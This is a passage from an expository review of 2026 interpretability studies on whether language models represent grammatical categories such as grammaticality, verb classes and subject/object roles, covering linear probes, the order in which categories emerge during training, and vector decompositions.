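Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, searched 25 models for directions instead of units. They subtracted the average vector of ungrammatical sentences from that of grammatical ones, and classified each new sentence by which side of the midpoint it fell on along this direction. In one experiment, they fitted a direction to each of 40 BLiMP phenomena and tested each direction on all 40.

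Directions often transferred to other phenomena. In Llama-3.1-8B, 94% of the combinations succeeded, compared with 8% in the smallest Pythia model. Excluding tests within the same category of phenomena lowered the success rate by only about two points on average. The directions tracked more than a sentence's probability. When Li and Kim fitted them to improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model.

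This is evidence for a general category of "grammatical", which the search for shared units had missed. The evidence is weaker than the success rates suggest, because a direction counted as a success if it beat one fitted to shuffled labels by as little as five points and the difference was statistically significant. Accuracy was about seven points higher within a category than between categories, so the vectors contain information specific to each category as well as something general. The test doesn't show that the models use the shared direction when they predict words.

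### When categories emerge in training

If a model computes with abstract categories, one might expect it to learn the category before the peculiarities of each word. Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, tested this in GPT-2 small. They compared verbs of giving, such as "sell", with verbs of motion, such as "walk". After "sold it to the", the next word is usually a recipient, while after "walked to the" it is usually a place. At 450 points in training, they measured how much the predicted next words differed between verbs, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

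D(P, Q) = H((P + Q)/2) − (H(P) + H(Q))/2

P and Q are the two sets of next-word probabilities, and H is entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. D is zero if P and Q are identical.

The two classes became distinguishable about 50 training steps before verbs within a class began to differ. For another pair of classes, both changes happened at the same time. A simple model that counted which words occur with each verb showed the opposite order. Jian and Manning concluded that GPT-2 learns abstractions first.

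They also found that categories emerge in sequence. Within 100 steps, the model began to distinguish verbs that need an object from verbs that don't. It began to distinguish verb classes after more than 100 steps and relative clauses after more than 1,000. But it didn't learn relative clauses as a single category. The median verb like "speak" or "meet" reached this stage at step 950, and the median verb of giving at step 1,900. Kumon and Yanaka's results suggest that such differences can disappear later. In Pythia 1B, a common filler-gap construction came close to its final pattern by step 4,000, while a rarer one was still developing at step 10,000. Both ended up using the same mechanism.

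The main argument from timing has a serious problem, because classes can seem to emerge first even in learners that have none. Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, simulated learners that store only separate statistics for each verb. In one version, a verb's predictions move smoothly from uniform probabilities towards their final values. Early on, the differences between verbs are tiny but already in roughly their final order, with "sell" closer to "give" than to "walk". The test for classes depends only on this order, so it can succeed immediately. The test for individual verbs takes longer to succeed because the average difference must pass a fixed threshold. Classes seemed to emerge first in 85% of the simulations.

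A second version counted words and added a constant k to every count, which makes the learner less sensitive to single observations. With k at 0.1 or below, individual verbs came first in at least 98% of simulations. With k at 1, classes came first in 70%. The difference between Jian and Manning's counting model and GPT-2 may therefore reflect only the counting model's sensitivity. GPT-2 could still be learning abstractions first, but the order of the two changes can't establish that.

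### How much of a word's vector says "subject"?

A more direct approach is to look for the category in the vectors themselves. In *Everyone Was Right*, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this for subjects and objects in six models. They took 49 nouns that occur in both roles and split each noun's average vector in each role into four parts:

M(word, role) = overall average + word + role + combination

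The role part is what all subjects, or all objects, have in common. The combination part is whatever is specific to, say, "dog" as a subject. They did the same for 78 words that can be nouns or verbs, such as "walk". These are the shares of the three varying parts in the final layer:

| Part | Subject or object | Noun or verb |
|---|---|---|
| word | 83–90% | 66–85% |
| role or part of speech | 5–10% | 4–8% |
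| combination | 5–9% | 10–24% |

The models have a shared component for subjects and objects, but the word-specific component is about as large and also contains information about the role. After removing the shared direction in the largest model of each family, the researchers could still tell a noun's subject uses from its object uses with 80% to 84% accuracy (chance is 50%). Some of the word-specific component may be a by-product of how neural networks learn. Small networks sometimes developed one, though usually a very small one, even when the researchers trained them on an artificial language that didn't need it.

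"Subject" therefore seems to be partly one category for these models and partly a collection of word-specific patterns. The shared part may reflect only that no verb has come before the subject when these left-to-right models process it. Testing subjects that follow their verb, as in "Here comes the dog", would help to show whether the shared part depends on being a subject or on the lack of an earlier verb.
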